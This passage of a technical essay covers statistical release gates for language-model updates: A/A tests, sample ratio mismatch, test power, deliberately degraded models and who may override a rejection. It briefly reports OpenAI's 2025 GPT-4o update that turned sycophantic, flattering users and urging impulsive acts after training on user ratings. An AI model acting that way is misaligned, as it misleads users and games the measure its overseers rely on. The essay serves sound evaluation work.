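| **New version** | 230 of 10,000 (2.30%) | 6,000 of 500,000 (1.20%) | 6,230 of 510,000 (1.22%) |

The percentages are conversion rates, the share of users who take a desired action, such as buying something. The new version has the higher rate on each day but the lower rate overall, because conversion rates were lower on Saturday for both versions, and 98% of the new version's users came that day, compared with 34% of the old version's.

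The same problem affects identical versions. If both had converted 2% of users on Friday and 1% on Saturday, the totals would have been 1.66% and 1.02%, and the version in the canary would have looked 39% worse. With this many users, the difference would have been statistically significant. This could also happen with a language model if, for example, people ask harder questions on weekdays than at weekends.

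One fix is to calculate the result for each stage separately and give each stage the same weight in both arms. *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2020) recommends averaging over stages. If each stage is weighted by its share of all users, the two days in Microsoft's example count equally. The old version then scores 1.51% and the new one 1.75%, a difference of 0.24 points in favor of the new version. The standard error of this difference is about 0.08 points, almost entirely because the new version had so few users on Friday.

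The other repair is to use only the last stage. On Saturday alone the difference was 0.20 points, with a standard error of 0.02, so discarding Friday's data makes the comparison almost four times as precise. But the last stage may not represent normal use. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog advises running it for at least a full week if behaviour depends on the day. Even that may not be enough if users stay in the arm they first joined, because frequent visitors tend to join early, so those who join in the last stage are mostly occasional visitors. Neither problem biases the gate against an identical model, since the last stage still splits its users at random, but the gate might miss a regression that mainly affects frequent users.

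The blog also simulates two million visitors to a fantasy football site, where a new page helps frequent visitors but deters occasional ones. When 10% of visitors see the new page throughout, the analyst correctly keeps the old page. When the share rises to 50% halfway through and the analyst combines the results from both halves, the new page wrongly appears better.

An A/A test with a fixed split can't detect this fault, so the lab should run the test through the same stages as a real release, or replay a traffic log with the same changes in the split.

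### Testing for missing users

A sample ratio mismatch is a split of traffic that differs from the plan by more than chance allows. The chi-squared test measures this by comparing the observed number of users O in each arm with the expected number E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

Suppose the lab plans a 50/50 split of a million users and records 501,000 in one arm and 499,000 in the other. Each arm is 1,000 users away from the expected 500,000, so

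χ² = 1,000² / 500,000 + 1,000² / 500,000 = 4.

The percentages alone can't show whether a split between two arms is sound, because the number of users also matters. With one million users, a 50.1/49.9 split gives a p-value of about 0.046. The same split would be unremarkable with 100,000 users (χ² = 0.4, p = 0.53) and almost impossible by chance with ten million (χ² = 40, p below one in a billion).

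Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* (2020) uses a p-value threshold of 0.0005, or a χ² of about 12.1. A lab that applied this test once to each of 100 canaries a year would get a false warning about once in 20 years. Real faults usually produce p-values far below the threshold. About 6% of Microsoft's experiments had a mismatch, as did about 10% of LinkedIn's experiments that analysed only some of the assigned users. The *Frequently Asked Questions* page on lukasvermeer.nl adds that both companies had spent years removing the causes, so a newer platform may well have a higher rate.

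In the best-known case, a team increased the number of cards in a rotating picture display on the MSN home page from 12 to 16 and expected people to use it more. The results showed less use, along with a warning of a sample ratio mismatch. Some visitors had used the new display so heavily that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them. After the team corrected this, the new version was significantly better. An A/A test would probably have passed, because with identical displays the filter would have removed about as many people from each arm.

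In a language-model canary, the missing users may be those with the worst experience. A server that crashes before it writes to the log leaves no record of the failure. The mismatch test is also weak in small canaries. Suppose a 1% canary should contain 10,000 of a million users but has only 9,700. Then

χ² = 300² / 10,000 + 300² / 990,000 ≈ 9.1,

with a p-value of 0.003, which doesn't reach Microsoft's threshold. If 10% of canary users had a failure and all 300 missing users were among them, the measured rate would fall from 10% to 7.2%. That shift is about nine times the standard error of the canary's rate, so the loss of these users could easily hide a regression. A lab that expects crashes of this kind should count users when it assigns them and compare that count with the number in the final analysis.

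When the test finds a mismatch, the gate should neither pass nor reject the candidate until someone finds the cause. Microsoft starts by testing each segment of users, such as those on one browser, because a fault often affects only one segment. If the analysis covers only some users, it also checks whether the full population has a mismatch. If it doesn't, the rule for selecting users is probably at fault. For example, a gate might examine only conversations in which the model searched the web. A candidate that searches more often would then face a different mix of questions from the baseline. Selecting conversations by the user's first message would avoid this, because neither model has influenced that message.

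A mismatch can also affect a single metric even when the numbers of users match. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which MSN opened links in a new browser tab instead of the same one. The home page's average loading time rose by 8.32%. Visitors no longer pressed the back button to return to the page, so there were 7.8% fewer page loads. The missing loads would have been unusually fast because the browser had saved the page. They would explain the whole increase only if they had taken about 2% of the average time, so something else may have contributed.

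A better language model could fail a gate for the same reason. If its first answers are good enough that users send fewer follow-up questions that can be answered quickly, its average response time will rise even though no individual answer is slower. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend reporting the numerator and denominator of every ratio alongside the ratio.

### The Edge browser's unexplained loss

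Sometimes a split has the right number of users but happens to put less active people in one arm. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes an experiment that changed the format of some of the data stored by the Edge browser. Users should not have noticed, but an important measure of engagement fell, with a p-value of 0.01. The team could not find a reason for the drop, and no other metric explained it.

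If the team was watching ten independent metrics, at least one would fall that low by chance in about 10% of experiments. But a storage change can do real harm, for instance by slowing the browser, so the team could not assume the result was a false alarm, and repeating the experiment would have taken time.

Microsoft's remedy is a retrospective A/A analysis, which calculates the same metric for the same two groups of users over a period before the experiment, when both had the old version. If the gap already existed then, the split was probably unlucky. Microsoft considers this useful but not conclusive evidence, and does not report what the analysis found for Edge.

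The earlier gap can also correct the result. Let z₀ be the difference between the groups before the test and z₁ the difference during it, each divided by its standard error. Let ρ be the correlation between a user's values in the two periods. If the versions are identical, the expected value of z₁ is ρz₀, and the corrected result is

z = (z₁ − ρz₀) / √(1 − ρ²).

A drop with a two-sided p-value of 0.01 has a z₁ of −2.58. Suppose ρ is 0.7. If the group was already 2 standard errors lower before the test, z becomes −1.65 and the p-value rises to 0.10. If the groups were equal before the test, z becomes −3.6 and the p-value falls to 0.0003, so real harm is much more likely. The lab should apply the correction to every canary, because correcting only the disappointing ones would excuse some bad results and leave good ones unquestioned.

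Labs can also avoid unlucky splits in advance. Microsoft's platform tries a few hundred seeds on past data and chooses the one with the fewest significant differences between the groups. Kohavi and colleagues suggest the simpler rule of trying another seed if an important metric has a p-value below 0.2 before the experiment. With one metric, and a correlation of 0.7 between its values before and during the experiment, this rule reduces the false-rejection rate of a two-sided 5% test to about 2%. An A/A test then has to select its splits in the same way, or it will overstate how often the gate rejects identical models.

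A lab can use these methods for any live metric where users' past behaviour predicts their future behaviour. They don't help with new users, who have no history. An earlier gap may come from carryover rather than chance, in which case the lab should reassign the users.

### Faults that identical arms cannot reveal

The same fault can affect both arms. A configuration error at Microsoft News once removed the search box from both arms of an experiment. User satisfaction and engagement fell sharply, but comparing the arms showed no difference. The team noticed only because it also compared the arms with a standard control, a group of ordinary users unaffected by any part of the experiment. A lab that creates a separate baseline group for its canary should likewise compare that group with the rest of its traffic.

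The arms can also affect each other, which statisticians call interference. Johari, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Interference Matter?*, analyse a booking site where customers in both arms compete for the same limited listings. Each booking makes a listing unavailable to later customers, so the observations are not independent. They prove that an A/A test still has the correct false-positive rate. If the observations are put in random order, with variance V and covariance C between any two, and the arms contain N₁ and N₀ customers, the true variance of the difference is

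(V − C) × (1/N₁ + 1/N₀).

The ordinary formula, which ignores the covariance, gives the same value on average. A shortage of listings lowers bookings in both arms alike, so it cancels out of the difference. This result holds only if the experiment assigns each observation separately, so it doesn't justify using the formula in gates like the first version of Ren and Ahn's, which assigned whole users but treated their turns as independent.

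In a real comparison, however, customers who book more because of a new version take listings that customers in the other arm would have booked. This lowers bookings in the other arm, so the measured gain is larger than the gain from giving everyone the new version. Johari and colleagues find that if a change affects bookings in the same direction however many listings are free, the false-positive rate remains correct and the exaggeration makes real effects easier to detect. But a change might raise bookings when listings are plentiful and lower them when listings are scarce. Its overall effect could then be zero while the test rejects much more than 5% of the time.

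Interference in a language-model canary could instead hide a regression. Models with different weights usually run on separate processors, but they may share other services, such as a sandbox that runs the code they write. Suppose the sandbox is busy 80% of the time and the candidate's programs take 10% longer to run. In a simple model of a queue, the average wait equals

load / (1 − load) × average running time.

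At full release, the load rises from 80% to 88% and the average wait doubles. In a 1% canary, the load rises only to 80.08%. The wait grows by less than 1%, and it grows for both arms because they share the queue. The gate would measure no difference in waiting time, and an A/A test would also pass. The lab could find the problem only by measuring how much sandbox time each model uses, or by testing the candidate under full load before release.

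## Testing the gate on known regressions and keeping it calibrated

A/A tests measure only false rejections, so a gate that never blocks anything passes all of them. A lab that adjusts its gate until every A/A test passes may end up with thresholds too loose to catch a real regression. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that checks on Meta's software releases catch nothing if they are too loose to ever fire.

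The lab should therefore also run the gate on models it has deliberately made worse. For similar tests of ordinary software, Davidovich and Chamley recommend in *Canary analysis* keeping a known good version and a known bad one, and adding faults to the code if no bad version exists. They also write that identical versions should always pass. That is too strict, because a gate with a 2% false-rejection budget should reject about one identical model in 50.

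### Building a graded set of bad models

The lab needs to test the gate on a series of models that runs from barely worse to much worse, because almost any gate can catch a model that produces nonsense. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built such a series, called TinyChange, to test methods for detecting changes in online models. They made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. The strength of each change rises in powers of two, with fine-tuning ranging from 1 to 512 steps. They compared each version with its original 1,000 times and each original with itself 1,000 times.

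TinyChange grades the versions by how much the model changed, not by how much worse it became. The researchers' own method, which tracks the probabilities a model gives to possible first words of its answer, can detect a single step of fine-tuning. A release gate that sensitive would reject every real update. For a gate, the lab should grade the versions by their measured loss:

1. Choose kinds of damage that could happen in practice, such as heavier quantisation, less reasoning effort, a shorter context or a harmful instruction in the system prompt.
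2. Make several strengths of each.
3. Measure each version's loss on a large set of questions that the gate doesn't use.
4. Run the whole gate many times on each version, with new questions each time if possible.
5. Plot the share of runs that the gate blocks against the size of the loss, with the A/A result at zero.

The separate questions in step 3 matter because the gate's own questions can't reveal damage that they don't test. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a similar method for software agents, could run into this problem. It changes an agent's prompt, tools, model or context and scores a test suite by the share of changes it detects. It leaves out a change if repeated trials find no significant difference, presuming that the change has no effect. Suppose a suite detects 60 of 100 changes, and the lab uses the same questions to dismiss 30 of the other 40 as harmless. The suite's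 score rises from 60% to 86% (60 of 70), although it detects no more changes than before.

The set should also include harmless changes. *AgentAssay*'s list includes replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym, which a good agent should tolerate. If the gate often blocks such a version, and the separate questions show no loss, the lab has found false rejections that an A/A test could not reveal. An undetected change is not always a miss. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three methods could reliably tell the 8-bit versions of two models from the originals. That is a failure for an auditor checking which model a provider is running, but not for a release gate if the 8-bit version is just as good.

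A few runs per version give only a rough detection rate. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a gate for updates to robot skills rejected all twelve injected regressions. By the same reasoning as for A/A runs without a rejection, its true detection rate could still be as low as 0.05^(1/12), or 78%, at 95% confidence. It takes 14 catches without a miss to show a rate above 80%, and 29 to show one above 90%. According to the paper, a regression can also go unnoticed when the success rate is zero both before and after it, even though a finer score reveals it. A benchmark on which the baseline scores close to zero has the same weakness.

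Testing a live canary this way is harder, because a lab should not give users a damaged model to test its gate. Meta's engineers instead replay a proposed check on 30 days of stored data, which cover ordinary days and known incidents. To test whether the gate catches faults smaller than any past incident, a lab can split a log of normal traffic as in an A/A test and change some of the successes in one half to failures. If real faults would mostly affect certain users, the lab should concentrate the failures in those users.

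### The price of a strict budget

For a paired benchmark, the lab can calculate the detection curve in advance. Kübler and colleagues give the probability of detecting a loss as

1 − Φ(z − δ√(N/p)),

where δ is the loss, N the number of questions, p the flip rate, and z the threshold in standard errors (1.645 for a 5% test and 3.09 for a 0.1% test). The term δ√(N/p) is the loss divided by its standard error. With 2,000 questions and a 10% flip rate, the standard error is 0.71 points, so a 1-point loss is 1.41 standard errors. The gate detects it with probability 1 − Φ(1.645 − 1.414), or 41%.

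| True loss (points) | 2,000 questions, 5% threshold | 2,000 questions, 0.1% threshold | 6,200 questions, 5% threshold | 15,500 questions, 0.1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.9% | 34% | 13% |
| 1 | 41% | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 88% | 40% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3 | over 99% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |

Detecting a 1-point loss 80% of the time takes about 6,200 questions at a 5% threshold. At a 0.1% threshold, the level for each check in the earlier 20-check gate, it takes about 15,500, or two and a half times as many. A lab that tightened the threshold but kept its 2,000 questions would catch the 1-point loss only 5% of the time.

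Detecting a loss of δ with 80% power takes (z + 0.84)² × p/δ² questions, where p is the flip rate and z is the critical value for the gate's threshold. Halving the loss therefore quadruples the number of questions needed. Kübler and colleagues explain that the number needed to detect a 0.2-point drop with 95% probability depends on the flip rate. At a 5% threshold, that takes about 270,000 questions if 10% flip and 81,000 if 3% do. Few labs have benchmarks that large, so most gates can't reliably detect such small losses in a single release.

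Averaging repeated answers to each question can raise power considerably, because Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. Suppose prediction noise accounts for 7 points of the 10% flip rate and data noise for the other 3. With four answers to each of the 2,000 questions, the variance per question falls from 0.10 to 0.03 + 0.07/4 = 0.0475, and the 5% test catches a 1-point loss 66% of the time. Asking 8,000 different questions once each would require the same number of answers and catch the loss 88% of the time.

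Comparing the calculated curve with the results on the graded set can also expose errors in the gate. If ignoring the pairing makes the gate's standard error 2.2 times too large, the gate will catch a 2-point loss about 21% of the time instead of 88%.

Passing a weak test is little evidence that the candidate is as good as the baseline. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance. Singh calculates how many questions such a claim needs by replacing the loss in the formula above with the margin. The median flip rate across 1,707 public comparisons was 12%. At that rate, a 2-point margin requires 1,855 questions and a 1-point margin about 7,400.

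Singh says these numbers give an 80% chance of showing that two equal models are within the margin in both directions. The chance is about 60%, because each of the two one-sided tests fails 20% of the time. But the numbers are right for a release gate, which needs only one of the two tests because it only has to show that the candidate isn't much worse.

### Should severe safety checks accept more false rejections?

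Suppose a model gets 100 updates a year, and one in 100 has a severe safety regression that lowers the score on one check by 2.5 standard errors. The earlier budget gave each safety check a 0.25% threshold. At that threshold, the check catches 38% of these regressions and rejects a sound update about once in four years. At 5%, it catches 80% but rejects about five sound updates a year. The looser threshold catches one more regression for every 11 extra false rejections. If the regression could, for example, lead the model to encourage suicidal users, catching it is surely worth more than 11 false rejections.

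However, about 86% of this check's rejections would then be false, and staff might start to ignore them all.

A second test can resolve most of this conflict. The lab holds any candidate that fails at the 5% threshold and tests it again on new prompts, with four times as much data. It rejects the candidate only if the second test also fails at 5%. The false-rejection rate is then 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, as in the original budget. The regression is five standard errors in the second test, which almost never misses it, so the gate still catches it 80% of the time. The larger test is needed for 5% of sound candidates, so the average amount of data rises by 20%. About five sound updates a year have to wait for the second test.

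Checks for severe safety problems should therefore accept more false alarms, but usually not more false rejections. If the lab can't get more data in time, perhaps because each test needs days of expert work, it should accept the extra false rejections when a miss would do enough harm.

### Three faults in Claude Code

More data would not have prevented every regression that reached users. Anthropic's account of its Claude Code faults in spring 2026 describes three changes that reached users for different reasons.

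One known regression came from a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression, and Anthropic released the instruction on April 16. After users complained, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

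A test with more statistical power might have caught this. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard error of about 2.1 points between single runs of a coding agent. With that error, a test at the 5% significance level detects a 3-point drop only 41% of the time, compared with about 88% if each version is run four times. But Anthropic doesn't say how large its original evaluations were, and the drop appeared only when the company added new ones. The original set may have lacked tasks that the instruction harmed.

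The caching fault made the model forget its earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour, so tests that used only fresh sessions could not have revealed it. Even a live canary could easily have missed it if idle sessions were rare. Suppose 5% of sessions go idle, and the fault raises their failure rate from 10% to 30%. The overall failure rate then rises by only 1 percentage point, and a one-sided test at the 5% significance level needs about 11,600 sessions in each arm to detect the rise 80% of the time. A test that deliberately leaves every session idle needs about 50 in each arm.

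Anthropic later used this fault as a known regression. It gave the faulty code to its automated code reviewer, along with the other code needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. Reusing a past incident this way is sensible, but one catch is little evidence of the detection rate, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

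In the third case, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. Its evaluations showed slightly lower intelligence, but the company judged that the faster answers were worth it. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change about a month later. Anthropic had misjudged how much loss users would accept, and a more powerful test would only have measured the size of the loss more precisely.

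Anthropic said its evaluations had missed three faults in how it served its models, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). A benchmark that scores only the final answer can miss such faults, so a gate for agents should also compare the number of errors and steps along the way.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. None of the evaluations OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy.

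A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident that users liked the model. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and the A/B tests judged the model by the same kind of ratings. When a lab trains a model on a measure, a better score on that measure is weak evidence that the model has improved. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

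One well-chosen test can catch more faults than many ordinary ones, but it can also increase false rejections. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studies gates for code that language models repaired after a change in a software library. With typical test inputs, the gate released 41% of the wrong repairs. After the researchers added a single input that exercised the documented change, it released 6.5%. On two harder sets of tasks, however, such inputs raised the false-rejection rate from 1.0–1.4% to about 4%. A lab that adds a check after an incident should therefore give it a share of the false-rejection budget and run new A/A tests.

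An update can also improve one measure while worsening another. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) compared successive versions of a text classifier. On one dataset, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%. The researchers then added extra spaces to 7,513 examples that both versions had classified correctly. The old version kept its answer on 69% of them, but the retrained version did so on only 45%. A gate that checked only accuracy would have passed this update no matter how many examples it used.

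A gate should not block every update that gets some old questions wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026) found in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* that newer models failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 programming problems that their predecessors had solved. A gate that allowed no such failures would block nearly every update. The lab should choose in advance the skills and harms it cares about and test each with enough questions.

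### From alerts to automatic rollback

Before a gate rolls back models automatically, it should stay within its false-rejection budget in A/A tests and catch the losses that matter at least 80% of the time on the graded set. It should also run for a while on real releases without being able to block them. Davidovich and Chamley suggest two ways to do this. The gate can record its verdict without affecting the release, or a person can review each verdict before the release continues. Waze, the navigation company, used the second method. Reviewers should write down their own judgement before they see the gate's verdict, because otherwise their agreement is weak evidence that the gate is right.

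This period mainly tests whether the gate works properly in the release process. Two months at 100 releases a year gives only about 17 verdicts, and a gate that rejects 10% of sound updates has a 17% chance of raising no false alarm in that time. The error rates therefore have to come from repeated benchmarks and replayed logs. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that there has been little formal study of canary releases for models whose data keep changing, so no strong evidence supports a particular waiting period. It seems better to wait until engineers have explained every alert and the gate has stopped a deliberate fault in a test environment.

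Teams can first automate the checks for crashes and failed requests, where a delay harms many users. They can automate checks on answer quality once they know those checks' error rates. Some results should still go to a person. *AgentAssay*'s gate, for instance, sends inconclusive results to manual review instead of blocking the release.

### Who may override a rejection

Engineers will sometimes be right to override the gate, but casual overrides let bad updates through. In the earlier example, the gate triggered 12.5 rollbacks a year, of which 4.5 were false. If engineers overrode half of those rollbacks at random, they would release about two more sound updates and four more bad ones. The gate's effective power would fall from 80% to 40%.

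The person who approves an override should not be responsible for shipping the update. They should give specific evidence that the rejection was wrong, such as a broken grader or a failed server. A general belief that the gate is noisy isn't enough, because the A/A tests measure that noise. For a severe safety check, a second person from the safety team should also agree. If nobody can find a cause, the lab should do its planned rerun on new data.

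Labs should make it easier to stop a release that the gate has passed. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that its metrics did not show, and letting them delay the update for a further test would have had little downside. Such delays can also be false rejections, so the lab should count them.

For each release, the lab should record the versions of the model and the gate, every check's result and standard error, all reruns and overrides with their reasons, and what happened afterwards. Davidovič and Beyer give Google's release tools only a pass or fail, without a p-value, so that no tool can apply its own threshold. This is a good rule for software, but people investigating a rejection still need the numbers.

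Meta has used such records to help reduce false alarms. Its system combines each verdict with later evidence, such as an engineer's assessment or whether the team tried to release the same change again, and labels it a true or false alarm. The owners of each check can see its error rates and test improvements on past data. Over one year, the system and other improvements reduced the false-positive rate across Meta from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 random failures and found that the system understated the rate only slightly. KL and colleagues don't define the rate exactly. If it is the share of failures that were false alarms, it can't be compared directly with a false-rejection budget. A successful second attempt is also weak evidence of a false alarm, because a gate with 80% power passes one in five bad updates by chance.

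### Which changes require new A/A tests

A gate can go out of calibration when the lab changes any part of it. Spotify recommends new A/A tests after changes to event logging, user assignment, metric calculations or statistical methods. A language-model gate also depends on its judge, questions and serving system.

| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model, grading prompt or rule for extracting answers | Grading noise and all stored scores | Grade the baseline again, then run a benchmark A/A test |
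| Question set | The flip rate and the kinds of loss that the gate can detect | Benchmark A/A test and graded set |
| Hardware or inference engine | Prediction noise and differences between the arms | A/A′ test of the old and new systems, then a benchmark A/A test |
| Metric code or logging | Standard errors and missing events | Thousands of log splits |
| User assignment or traffic split | Which users each arm receives | Live A/A test, including the test for sample ratio mismatch |
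| Thresholds, number of checks or timing of looks | The error rates of the whole gate | Replay of earlier A/A runs, then the graded set |

Small changes to the grading code can change scores a lot. Singh changed only the rule that extracts a model's final answer from its text, and one model's score on a set of school maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If a gate compared a candidate graded under the new rule with a baseline score stored under the old one, the candidate would look 33 points better than it was, and the gate would miss almost any regression.

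Calibration can drift even when nobody has changed the gate. Meta found that a well-tuned check could become inaccurate as the service and its users changed, often after the check's owner had moved on. Standing A/A tests can catch some of this drift, but they won't show that the gate has stopped detecting regressions. Each accepted update also becomes the new baseline, and a better model may answer nearly every question on an old benchmark correctly. The lab should therefore rebuild the graded set from the new baseline after each major release and check that the gate still catches the losses it was designed to catch.
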